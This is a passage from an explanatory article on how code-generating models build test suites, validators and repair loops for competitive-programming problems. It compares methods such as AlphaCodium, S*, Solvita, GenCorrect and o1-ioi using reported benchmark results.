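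Adding the successful attacks to CodeContests+ raised the share of wrong programs it rejected from about 85% to 96%. The gain on other wrong programs is probably smaller, because the agent wrote these tests to break particular programs. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence on this by rescoring programs from several models with the new tests. The share of problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solved with one program fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and the share for Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini with the old tests and slightly behind it with the new ones.

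On ordinary problems, CodeContests+ with these attacks rejects 4.1% of correct programs, while CodeContests rejects 1.0%. Shi and colleagues regard the higher rate as a strength, arguing that the extra rejections expose bugs the official judge missed. This is possible, as the Codeforces program that printed 2 instead of 3 shows. Human experts also inspected 600 of the new tests and found them all valid. But the new tests account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the difference. CodeContests+ already rejected 4.0% of correct programs without them, and the inspection doesn't show whether those rejections were right.

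### Why a new problem is harder

All of these suites depend on programs already known to be correct. Li and colleagues used 30 per problem, and HardTests used up to eight. CodeContests+, AutoCode and CodeHacker also took their expected outputs from correct solutions. HardTests also showed GPT-4o a correct program while the model wrote the generators, validators and checkers, because this made valid inputs more likely. Researchers also need programs with official verdicts to measure how good their tests are.

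Such programs can be hard to obtain even for old problems. Of the 47,100 problems that He and colleagues collected, only 32,500 had a program labelled correct and used ordinary text input and output. The researchers produced tests for 26,600 of these. For 6.6% of the 32,500, every program labelled correct was wrong, and for another 5.9%, the programs disagreed too much for the researchers to keep any test.

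During a contest, a system has no accepted programs for the problems it is trying to solve. It can still write generators and validators, since these depend only on the problem statement. But it has no trusted source of outputs, and it can't check whether its tests reject correct programs. This is why Li and colleagues couldn't use their mutation method in AlphaCode itself and instead trained a model to generate test inputs without expected outputs. A brute-force program can supply some of the missing outputs, but only for small inputs and only if it is based on a correct reading of the problem.

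It is also hard to build a correct test suite for a newly invented problem. In AutoCode, a model changed the conditions of an existing Codeforces problem, then wrote a new statement, a fast solution and a brute-force solution. AutoCode accepted the problem only if the checker found that the two solutions agreed on every test the brute-force solution finished in time. This "dual verification" raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%.

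About one accepted problem in 17 therefore still had a wrong solution. Like any stress test, this check misses errors that both programs share or that appear only on large inputs.

### When a validator misses a constraint

If a model writes a faulty validator, the validator may reject the example inputs, which reveals the fault. But if the model overlooks a constraint entirely, the validator will usually accept the examples, and it will also accept inputs that violate that constraint. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect this.

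The paper's example validator has a gap of this kind. The problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries must not overlap, so the validator checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether any of their borders cross. Two countries with identical borders overlap completely, but neither condition holds, so the validator accepts them.

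An input that the problem doesn't permit could make a correct program fail. Suppose the task is to find the fewest colours needed to give neighbouring countries on a map different colours. The four colour theorem guarantees that four are enough for any real map of connected countries, so a program can try one, two and three colours and otherwise print 4. If a test contains five countries with identical borders, each borders all the others, and a reference solution that tries every number of colours would print 5. The suite would then reject the first program, although it is correct on every permitted map.

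Validators sometimes leave out a constraint deliberately. In their prompt, He and colleagues tell the model to skip a constraint if checking it would take too long or make the code too complex. In one example, the input must come from a hidden rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to $n$. Checking this would require solving the problem, so the validator checks only the input's length and range. He and colleagues reason that a generator can easily start from a real rearrangement and is unlikely to make a mistake. This is sensible, but if the generator does make a mistake, the validator won't catch it.

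AutoCode makes three validators compete, but this may not help much, because the same model writes both the validators and the 40 inputs that test them. If the model overlooks a constraint, it is unlikely to write an input that violates that constraint. CodeHacker's agent searches more actively for invalid inputs that its validator accepts and valid ones that it rejects. Even so, human experts had to write or repair the validator or checker in just under 5% of cases, mainly on hard problems. One type of constraint that caused trouble was a guarantee that a network contains a route through every point exactly once, which can be very hard to verify.

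Validators can also be too strict. In the running example, a model might write a validator that wrongly requires every list to contain a positive number. It would accept the example [1, -2, 3] but discard [-5, -2] and every other list that could expose the empty-block program. The remaining tests would all be valid and have the right answers, but the empty-block program would pass them all.

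## Do test results help a model repair its program?

Besides choosing among programs, a system can return failed tests to the model and ask for a corrected version. This can solve problems for which none of the first programs was right, which selection alone can't do. But a wrong test is more dangerous in repair than in selection, because it can lead the model to break a correct program.

### The repair loop

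The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. The system runs the program on the available tests.
3. If the program passes them all, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, the system returns the results to the model, asks for a revision and runs that in turn, usually for only a few rounds.

The results can take several forms. Apart from the timeout, the examples below are for the empty-block program.

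| Feedback | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Wrong answer on test 2 | Which input failed and why |
| Failed test | [-5, -2]: expected -2, printed 0 | Which line is wrong |
| Trace | `best` stays at 0 after -5 and after -2 | Whether 0 is a permitted answer |
| Timeout (quadratic program) | Over 2 seconds on 200,000 numbers | A faster algorithm |

Official judges reveal little about why a program failed. For example, a prompt in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) includes a judge's feedback as one line, "Wrong Answer at testcase 1 (Score: 0/100)". During a contest, the model can see a failed test in full only if it comes from the examples in the statement or from tests that the system makes itself. The judge's feedback is therefore reliable but short on detail, and more detailed feedback may be wrong.

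Fixing one fault can also introduce another. *A-ProS* (2026) describes GPT-4's attempts at one problem, with a DeepSeek model criticising its programs. The verdict went from wrong answer to timeout and back to wrong answer before the judge accepted a revision. During these attempts, GPT-4 replaced a quadratic method with a linear one.

### Repair or a fresh start?

Each revision takes about as much compute as a new program, so a fair test compares self-repair with using the same compute to write new programs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison using the benchmark's true tests. On 300 APPS problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and revised each one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and revised each ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many as with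 22 new programs. It seems better to start from many different programs, because one of them is more likely to be nearly right.

GPT-4's main weakness in repairing its programs was diagnosing the errors. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With their explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's revisions were correct, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. On competition-level problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80.

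Two studies from 2026 suggest that repair works better with stronger models. One of them, *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two smaller models had success rates 6 to 7 percentage points lower when given their failed program and placebo feedback than when starting afresh. Replacing the placebo with real test feedback made no significant difference at any size.

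*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair with five fresh programs on HumanEval, using four models. The three stronger models did at least as well with repair. For example, Scout solved 89.6% of problems with repair and 86.0% with fresh programs. Repair also used 11–54% fewer tokens across the four models. However, the two methods used different sampling settings, with no randomness in the repair runs, so feedback may not explain all of the difference.

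### AlphaCodium

AlphaCodium was an early system that built a longer procedure around the repair loop. Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024), in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium*, describe these stages:

1. The model restates the problem in bullet points, which they call problem reflection, and explains why each example input leads to its output.
2. It describes two or three possible solutions in words and ranks them.
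3. It writes six to eight more tests for cases that the examples miss. It then writes the tests out again, correcting any wrong answers it notices.
4. It writes a first program, trying again if necessary until one passes or comes close.
5. It repairs the program on the example tests.
6. It repairs the program on its own tests, one at a time.

The last stage uses what Ridnik and colleagues call test anchors. Every test the program passes becomes an anchor, starting with the example tests. When the program fails a new test, AlphaCodium treats the program as wrong and has the model revise it, but the revision must still pass all the anchors.

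Ridnik and colleagues compared AlphaCodium with a single carefully written prompt on CodeContests, allowing five submissions per problem (pass@5).

| Model | Validation: one prompt | Validation: AlphaCodium | Test: one prompt | Test: AlphaCodium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 33 billion parameters | 7% | 20% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 12% | 29% |

These gains are large, but the comparison doesn't show what produced them. Ridnik and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the reflection, the extra tests or the anchors one at a time. AlphaCodium also called the model 15 to 20 times per submission, or about 100 times for five submissions. A fairer baseline would be to have the model write about 100 programs, discard those that fail the example tests and submit five of the rest. The researchers did list some additions that made no difference,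 including a trace of the last 50 lines executed and copies of earlier failed programs.

The earlier scores are now out of date. In the *Solvita* experiments of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 40.0% of the CodeContests test problems with a single program per problem. AlphaCodium raised this to 60.6%, so the procedure as a whole still helped a much stronger model, though again at a higher cost.

### How a wrong answer breaks a correct program

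Suppose AlphaCodium starts with the correct linear program, and the model has written 0 as the expected answer for [-1].

| Test | Expected | Linear program prints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, -2, 3] | 3 | 3 | Becomes an anchor |
| [2, 2] | 4 | 4 | Becomes an anchor |
| [-1] | 0 (wrong) | -1 | The model revises the program |

The easiest revision is to change the last line to `print(max(best, 0))`. The new program prints the expected 0 and still passes both anchors, so AlphaCodium keeps it. But it now gives the wrong answer for every list of negative numbers.

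Anchors would have prevented this if the test for [-5, -2], whose correct answer is -2, had come first, because the linear program would have passed it and the revision would have failed it. But AlphaCodium sorts its tests from easy to hard, so a test with one number would probably come before a test with two.

Anchors can also keep a bug in the program. If the first program is the empty-block program, it passes the wrong test for [-1], which becomes an anchor. When the program later fails on [-5, -2], AlphaCodium will reject the correct repair, because a correct program prints -1 for [-1]. The only revisions that pass both tests are inconsistent, such as a program that treats lists of one number differently.

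*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o wrote a correct function for a HumanEval problem, along with a test that expected 1 where the right answer was 4. After the function failed this test, GPT-4o abandoned its correct reading of the problem and produced a wrong function.

### Repair with true and self-written tests

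Chen, Tao and colleagues measured how often this kind of harm outweighs the benefit. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for each problem, then had up to two rounds to repair the program. The feedback gave the failed input, expected output and actual output. For comparison, the models also repaired their programs using true tests. These are the shares of problems solved on HumanEval+.

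| Model | Before repair | True tests | Self-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

All four models improved with true tests and got worse with tests they wrote themselves. True tests help partly because a correct program passes them, so the model doesn't change it. A correct program often fails at least one self-written test, even when most of the tests are right. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were correct, but all ten were correct for only 59% of the problems. Asking for 20 tests instead of ten lowered that share to 48%, and GPT-4o's score after one round of repair fell slightly, from 84.1% to 83.5%.

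*Reflexion* (2023) had reported better results with up to six self-written tests. GPT-4 explained each failure in words before revising its program, and its score on HumanEval rose from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%. *Reflexion* attributes the drop to false positives. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

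False positives can explain why the score didn't rise, but probably not why it fell. If a wrong first program passes the tests, the loop stops and the problem stays unsolved, as it would have without the loop. Apart from chance, the score can fall only if the loop changes correct programs into wrong ones. This could happen often, because 59% of the programs that failed GPT-4's tests on MBPP were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

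### Do these results carry over to contest problems?

Wrong tests put fewer correct programs at risk when problems are hard, because fewer programs are correct. Suppose a model's tests reject 30% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the model tries to repair 27 correct programs and 8 wrong ones. If only 20 are correct, it tries to repair 6 correct programs and 64 wrong ones.

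Chen, Tao and colleagues found this shift when they moved to 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval and MBPP, most programs that failed the self-written tests were correct, while on LiveCodeBench most were wrong. They also compared three kinds of feedback to the model: only the fact that its program had failed, the details of the failed test, or a trace of the program's variables without an expected output or a verdict. The table gives the scores after two rounds.

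| Model | Before repair | Verdict only | Failed test | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.8% | 34.7% | 32.0% | 36.4% |

Only GPT-4o improved when given its own verdicts or failed tests. Adding detail to this feedback never helped and sometimes hurt, presumably because a model shown a wrong expected output can break its program by trying to match it. Execution traces avoid this problem, and all four models improved with them, but only by about two to seven problems out of 450.

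The share of programs that start out correct can't fully explain the results. With details of failed tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the hardest problems fell from 16.4% to 8.6%, although few of its programs were correct at the start. Tests are also less accurate on hard problems, as Li and Yuan found when they compared LeetCode with HumanEval. The results on easy functions are therefore a reason to worry about wrong answers in tests for hard problems too, but they don't predict the size of the loss. In *Reflexion*, for example, GPT-4 went from solving three of 40 hard LeetCode problems to six.

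### Writing a test that exposes the error

To be useful for repair, a test needs an input on which the program fails and the right answer for that input. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) measured both on 170 wrong programs for short Python problems. The programs had subtle errors and passed at least half of the true tests.

Prasad and colleagues also trained models to write better tests, using a method they call UTGen. They had a model introduce errors into correct programs and find inputs that exposed those errors. The correct programs supplied the expected output for each input, and the model then learned from these examples.

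| Model and method | Input exposes the error | Answer is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, without seeing the program | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, seeing the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after UTGen training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o, without seeing the program | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, seeing the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Seeing the wrong program helped the small Qwen model find inputs that exposed the bug, but the model then gave the wrong expected output more often. These inputs are often edge cases, whose correct outputs are harder to work out. GPT-4o did not have this trade-off, but only a third of its tests were useful.

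Showing a model a faulty program can also mislead it when it writes tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that many tests written from faulty code confirmed the fault. On average, only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to write more tests that confirmed the fault. Prasad and colleagues may have reduced this effect by explicitly asking for a test that would make the program fail.

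The UTDebug repair loop has two safeguards against wrong tests. The model works out each test's expected output eight times, and UTDebug keeps the test only if more than half of the attempts agree. UTDebug also accepts a revision only if it passes more of the generated tests than before. After three rounds of repair, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had fixed 29.4% of the 170 programs with UTGen's tests, 24.1% with tests the untrained model wrote after seeing the program, and 16.5% without tests.

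The vote mattered more than the check on revisions. On a broader set of 325 wrong programs, the model fixed 37.5% with both safeguards, 34.4% without the check and 26.2% without the vote. But all the programs in these experiments were wrong at the start, so the results don't show how well the safeguards protect correct programs.

### S*: repair many programs, then separate them

In S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 16 programs and revises each one for up to two rounds, using only the example tests and not test answers it wrote itself. S* then groups the programs by their outputs on new inputs, as AlphaCode did. For each pair of groups, S* takes one program from each, and a model writes inputs intended to make the two behave differently. S* runs both programs on these inputs, and the model decides which did better. S* submits a program from the group that wins the most comparisons.

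In the running example, the model might choose the input [-5, -2], for which the linear program outputs -2 and the empty-block program outputs 0. Choosing between these two outputs is easier than working out an answer with no candidates to compare. The model will still choose 0 if it interprets the problem as allowing an empty block.

On 511 LiveCodeBench problems, S* did better than repair alone or choosing from the largest group.

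| Model | One program | Largest group | Repair alone | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 47.4% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 62.1% | 67.3% | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 85.7% |
| o1-mini | 76.5% | 81.6% | 79.9% | 85.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, and repair alone helped them little or made them worse. This may be partly because the weaker GPT-4o mini revised their programs. S* also used more computation than the other methods, so the table doesn't show how they compare with equal computation.

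Li, Cao and colleagues also tested whether S* should keep repairing programs using tests the model wrote itself, as AlphaCodium does. The extra tests brought no consistent improvement, and repair on the example tests stopped helping after two or three rounds. This is the closest result to the missing AlphaCodium ablation, and it suggests that AlphaCodium's extra tests may not have contributed much.

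The researchers compared four methods of choosing the final program on newer LiveCodeBench problems, using eight programs from each of four models. Choosing at random among programs that passed the example tests solved an average of 53.8% of the problems. Choosing with self-written tests solved 55.3% when the four models' results are averaged, although the paper prints 53.1%. Having a model judge the code without running it solved about 55.7%, and choosing with the inputs S* selected solved 57.5%. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) describes a later method that finds inputs by fuzzing, which means automatically trying many variations, and then chooses a program without further model calls.

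S* stops repairing a program once the program passes the example tests, so it wouldn't try to repair any of the three programs in the running example. *RefineRL* (2026) addresses this by having the model keep revising even after the local tests pass. Models with 4 billion parameters then did better on contest problems than baselines with 32 billion, but they had also been trained to revise, so the result isn't due to the extra revisions alone.

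### Solvita

*Solvita* combines repair with more carefully checked tests. It divides the work among four agents, all using the same language model:

- The Planner restates the problem formally and chooses a type of algorithm.
- The Solver writes and repairs the program.
- The Oracle builds a test suite, with a generator, a validator and, where necessary, a checker.
- The Hacker looks for inputs that break programs the Oracle's tests have accepted.

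Once its own solution has passed the example tests, the Oracle checks that solution's outputs on new inputs independently, such as with a custom checker or another solution. If too few outputs agree, it discards the suite and tries another type of solution. *Solvita* calls the surviving tests "certified", but this means only that they passed these checks. In the running example, if two programs both allowed an empty block, they would agree on the wrong answer for [-1], and 0 would be certified.

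With GPT-5.4, the Oracle and Hacker together rejected 90.6% of wrong programs and accepted 95.4% of correct ones in a test on programs with known verdicts. The loop would therefore try to repair about one correct program in 20, far fewer than with the tests in the earlier studies.

The Solver repairs a program by replacing only the lines it identifies as wrong, and it keeps the change only if the program still passes every test it passed before. With GPT-5.4 and up to eight rounds, this solved 82.4% of CodeContests problems, while rewriting the whole program each time solved 75.8%. Rewriting often broke parts that had worked. But some programs, such as the quadratic one, need a different algorithm. *Solvita* notes that the Solver can treat a fundamental flaw as a local one and accumulate inconsistent edits.

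The agents also keep a record of past problems, which Solvita uses to guide its work on later ones. The next table shows the effects of this record and of the loop separately, with GPT-5.4 as the model. AetherCode is a set of 400 problems from leading contests.

| System | CodeContests | AetherCode |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Solvita without experience | 67.7% | 35.0% |
| Solvita after training on past problems | 82.4% | 49.3% |
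| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent | 81.8% | 48.5% |

The loop accounts for most of the gain, but it adds planning, tests, attacks and several attempts at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test results contributed, or how well GPT-5.4 would have done with the same budget of fresh programs. Codex CLI came within a percentage point of Solvita on both sets without Solvita's specialised agents, although it used considerably more tokens.

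### Repair with the official judge's feedback

A system that is allowed to submit several programs can also use the official scores as feedback. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, an Nvidia method that does this in up to five rounds. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ from one another. GenCorrect then gives the model the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs to use in the next round.

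On the 2025 IOI problems, GenCorrect raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 360.6 points after the first round to 468.2 after the fifth. A 550-billion-parameter model went from 343.9 to 502.0. Both final scores exceeded the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Some of the gain would probably have occurred without feedback, since each round also added up to 200 new programs and ten submissions. The two models scored 461 and 505 when they wrote 200 independent programs and could submit them all. GenCorrect reached similar scores with 50 submissions, but it generated up to five times as many programs.

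Ficek and colleagues then adapted the larger model and the procedure for the 2026 IOI and ran the system live under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 of 600 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

Repair helped less on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the judge's feedback was only pass or fail. The average number of problems solved rose from 8.6 to 9.4 for the smaller model and from 9.0 to 9.6 for the larger one, with no further gain after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict gives the model too little information. For example, an IOI score can show that a program is correct but too slow for the largest inputs, while an ICPC program that passes all but one test gets the same verdict as one that passes none.

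## How much is lost when self-checks replace the official judge?

GenCorrect could send ten programs to the official judge in every round and learn their real scores. A system without that access has to rely on its own checks. How far it can trust them depends partly on the checks themselves and partly on how often the model writes a correct program.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's programs for a problem are correct. The tests accept a share $t$ of the correct programs, which is the true positive rate, and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, which is one minus the true negative rate. The chance that an accepted program is correct is then

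$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}.$$

The share of accepted programs that are correct depends on how many of the candidates were correct, as well as on the tests. If tests accept every correct program and 4% of the wrong ones, and ten of 1,000 programs are correct, those ten pass along with about 40 wrong ones, so only about 20% of the accepted programs are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 are correct, the same tests accept all 500 and 20 wrong ones, so about 96% of the accepted programs are correct.

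Passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $t/f$, which is 25 here. Raising the chance from 1% to 90% would require multiplying the odds by about 900, so the tests could accept only one in 900 wrong programs. False negatives also matter because they lower $t$. If the tests rejected half of the correct programs and still accepted 4% of the wrong ones, the chance that a passing program is correct would fall from 20% to 11%.

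Self-verification is more difficult on hard problems because the model writes fewer correct programs for them and, as Li and Yuan found on LeetCode, also writes less accurate tests.

### Programs that pass their own tests

Usami, Hara and colleagues measured error rates for self-checks in an October 2026 audit, *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*. They had Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, write short Python functions for HumanEval+ tasks, with at least three tests for each function in the same response. Each model made four attempts at each task in two separate sets of 32 tasks, or 128 attempts per set. The researchers accepted an attempt if its tests had the required form and the function passed them. They then compared these verdicts with the results of the much larger HumanEval+ test suite.

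| Model and task set | Passed the larger suite | Accepted by own tests | Accepted, but failed the suite | Rejected, but passed the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first set | 119 | 80 | 4 | 43 |
| gpt-oss, first set | 113 | 100 | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen, second set | 113 | 83 | 4 | 34 |
| gpt-oss, second set | 112 | 107 | 9 | 14 |

Between 92% and 95% of the accepted functions passed the larger suite, compared with 88–93% of all attempts. Checking the functions against their own tests therefore added only two to seven percentage points to the pass rate.

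The error rates are high. On the first set, gpt-oss wrote 15 functions that failed the larger suite, and its own tests accepted seven of them. They also rejected 20 of the 113 functions that passed. At these rates, passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about 1.8. If 1% of the programs for a contest problem were correct, an accepted program would be correct less than 2% of the time. Fifteen wrong functions are too few for a precise estimate, and the rates for contest problems could be better or worse. But the example shows that a very weak check can still have a 93% success rate on easy tasks.

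Many of the false negatives came from failed imports. The prompt didn't name the file that would hold the function, and Qwen's tests often tried to import it from a file that didn't exist. When Usami and colleagues made these imports work, the number of good functions that Qwen's tests rejected fell from 43 to 23 on the first set and from 34 to 20 on the second. Other tests expected wrong answers. One task adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a string, and for "woArBld" a test expected 213 instead of 131 because it counted the "r" as a capital. Two other scripts each expected two different answers from the same call, so no ordinary function could pass them.

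Fixing the imports didn't change the final results. For each task, the researchers returned the first accepted function, if there was one. On the first set, Qwen's choice passed the larger suite for 29 tasks and failed it for one, and the other two tasks had no accepted function. Rejecting a correct program does little harm if the model has written another correct one for the same task, which is common with easy functions but much rarer with hard contest problems.

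### Why more samples don't cure weak tests

If a model generates ten times as many programs, the tests accept about ten times as many correct ones and ten times as many wrong ones, so the formula gives the same result as before. Extra samples help when the tests would otherwise accept nothing, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, study a system that generates programs until one passes the tests and returns that one. They show that false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass, limit the system's accuracy however much computing power it uses. A weaker model can't match a stronger one by generating more programs if its accepted programs are correct less often than the stronger model's first attempts.

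The paper also explains why later attempts are less reliable. It divides problems into easy and hard ones. By its estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of problems are easy, and Llama solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. Each time the tests reject a program, the problem is more likely to be hard. The paper's formulas give these results for problems on which the tests have rejected every earlier attempt.

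| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy | Chance that a program accepted now is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

With a single attempt, the system returns a correct program for 56% of problems and a wrong one for 11%. With unlimited attempts, those figures would rise to 72% and 28%. A program accepted on the third attempt or later is more likely to be wrong than right. Resampling helps here, but a model that was right 80% of the time on its first attempt would do better, however many attempts this system made.

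The best number of attempts depends on the penalty for a wrong program. In this example, if the penalty equals the reward for a correct program, the system should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is twice the reward, it should stop after one. In experiments with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found that no more than five attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was four times the reward. Contests penalize wrong programs less. At the IOI, a wrong program loses no points and only uses up one of 50 submissions.

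These experiments used short functions and tests written by people, with no false negatives. Stroebl and colleagues leave open how the results would change if a model wrote the tests, though they expect the problem could get worse. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

*Large Language Monkeys* reached a more hopeful conclusion about drawing samples and a similar one about choosing among them. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, which for programs is the same as pass@k. On CodeContests, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one program to 7.1% with 10,000. For many models and tasks, coverage $c$ after $k$ samples roughly followed the curve

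$$c \approx \exp(a\,k^{b}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Both are negative when coverage rises, so the curve climbs towards 1 as $k$ grows.

The Gemma figures also show how hard it is to choose a correct program. If 0.02% of all programs are correct and they all belong to 7.1% of the problems, those problems average about 28 correct programs per 10,000. Tests that accepted 4% of wrong programs would also accept about 400 wrong ones, so only about 7% of the accepted programs would be correct.

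High coverage can result partly from errors in the tests. Brown and colleagues scored programs with the CodeContests tests, which sometimes accept wrong programs, and with 10,000 attempts even a rare false positive has many chances to occur. For 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, the tests also rejected at least one solution that the dataset labels correct.

The clearest measurements of how well a method chooses among samples come from maths problems. Llama 3 8B gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples, and to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing an answer by majority vote, by the highest score from another model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. A vote settles on the model's most common answer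 after about 100 samples, and a few rare correct answers can't change the result.

However, the correct answers weren't just lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers to easier maths problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. A better selection method could therefore have used the reasoning to identify correct answers.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

OpenAI built a more elaborate method of selection for the 2024 IOI. Its system, o1-ioi, was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming. As *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* explains, the system treated each subtask as a separate problem and chose programs as follows:

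1. The model wrote 10,000 programs. The paper gives this number per subtask in one passage and per problem in another.
2. The model wrote generators for random test inputs, as well as several validators. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256 inputs for each subtask.
3. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all 256 inputs.
4. It scored each program using a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests. A group's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from that group.
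5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

OpenAI set the penalty weights by simulating contests from earlier years. Requiring only 75% of validators to agree guards against a single faulty validator that rejects good inputs, but it doesn't help if most validators overlook the same constraint.

The system also used the official judge's verdicts. Once a program had solved a subtask, o1-ioi stopped working on that subtask and used the program's outputs to check programs for harder ones. Suppose the running example had an easy subtask with lists of up to 1,000 numbers. The judge would accept the quadratic program there, giving o1-ioi trusted outputs for short lists. If one of those lists had only negative numbers, o1-ioi could discard every empty-block program before it tried the full problem. This is like stress testing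 with a brute-force solution, except that the judge has confirmed that the solution is correct.

o1-ioi finished only in the 49th percentile. It scored 213 points, compared with 156 for choosing submissions at random and 362.14 for submitting all 10,000 programs. Self-verification doesn't explain all of the 57-point gain over random choice, because the judge's verdicts guided the later submissions.

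On simulated Codeforces contests, the simplest part of the method contributed the most.

| Method of selection | o1-ioi's rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1807 | 93rd |
| Drop programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| Full method | 2214 | 98th |

The example tests account for 285 of the 407 points gained. They are few and weak, but they come with the problem and their answers are correct. The generated inputs, the groups and the learned score together account for the other 122.

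### What changed with o3

OpenAI later ran its next model, o3, on the same IOI problems. It simply submitted the 50 of 1,024 programs that had taken the most computation, and o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

The comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* changes more than the selection method. OpenAI also trained o3 more, gave it whole problems instead of separate subtasks, and sampled far fewer programs.

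At least part of o3's improvement over o1-ioi must have come from better programs, because even a perfect choice among o1-ioi's programs would have scored no more than 362.14, 33 points less than o3. The rest of o3's lead could come from better programs, better checks during its reasoning, or both. OpenAI published no score for 50 random o3 programs or for all 1,024, so it is unknown how much choosing the programs with the longest computations helped.

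The same rule did worse than random choice for another model, gpt-oss-120b. Nvidia researchers tested it on the 2025 IOI problems by submitting the programs with the longest reasoning. These programs scored 277 points, compared with 300 for programs chosen at random. A model may reason for a long time because it is checking its work or because it cannot find a solution.

### GenCluster

That experiment comes from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main method, GenCluster, begins much like o1-ioi. For each of the contest's 39 subtasks, gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs, 100 input generators and 100 validators. GenCluster kept 100 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs on those inputs. It dropped any group whose programs failed to produce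 an output for some input.

GenCluster then held a tournament between the groups. The program with the longest reasoning represented its group, and each group played ten matches against random opponents. In each match, gpt-oss-120b read the problem and both programs and chose the better one. GenCluster varied the order of the two programs because models are often biased towards one position. It ranked the groups by wins and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask and moving to the next when the official judge gave a program full marks.

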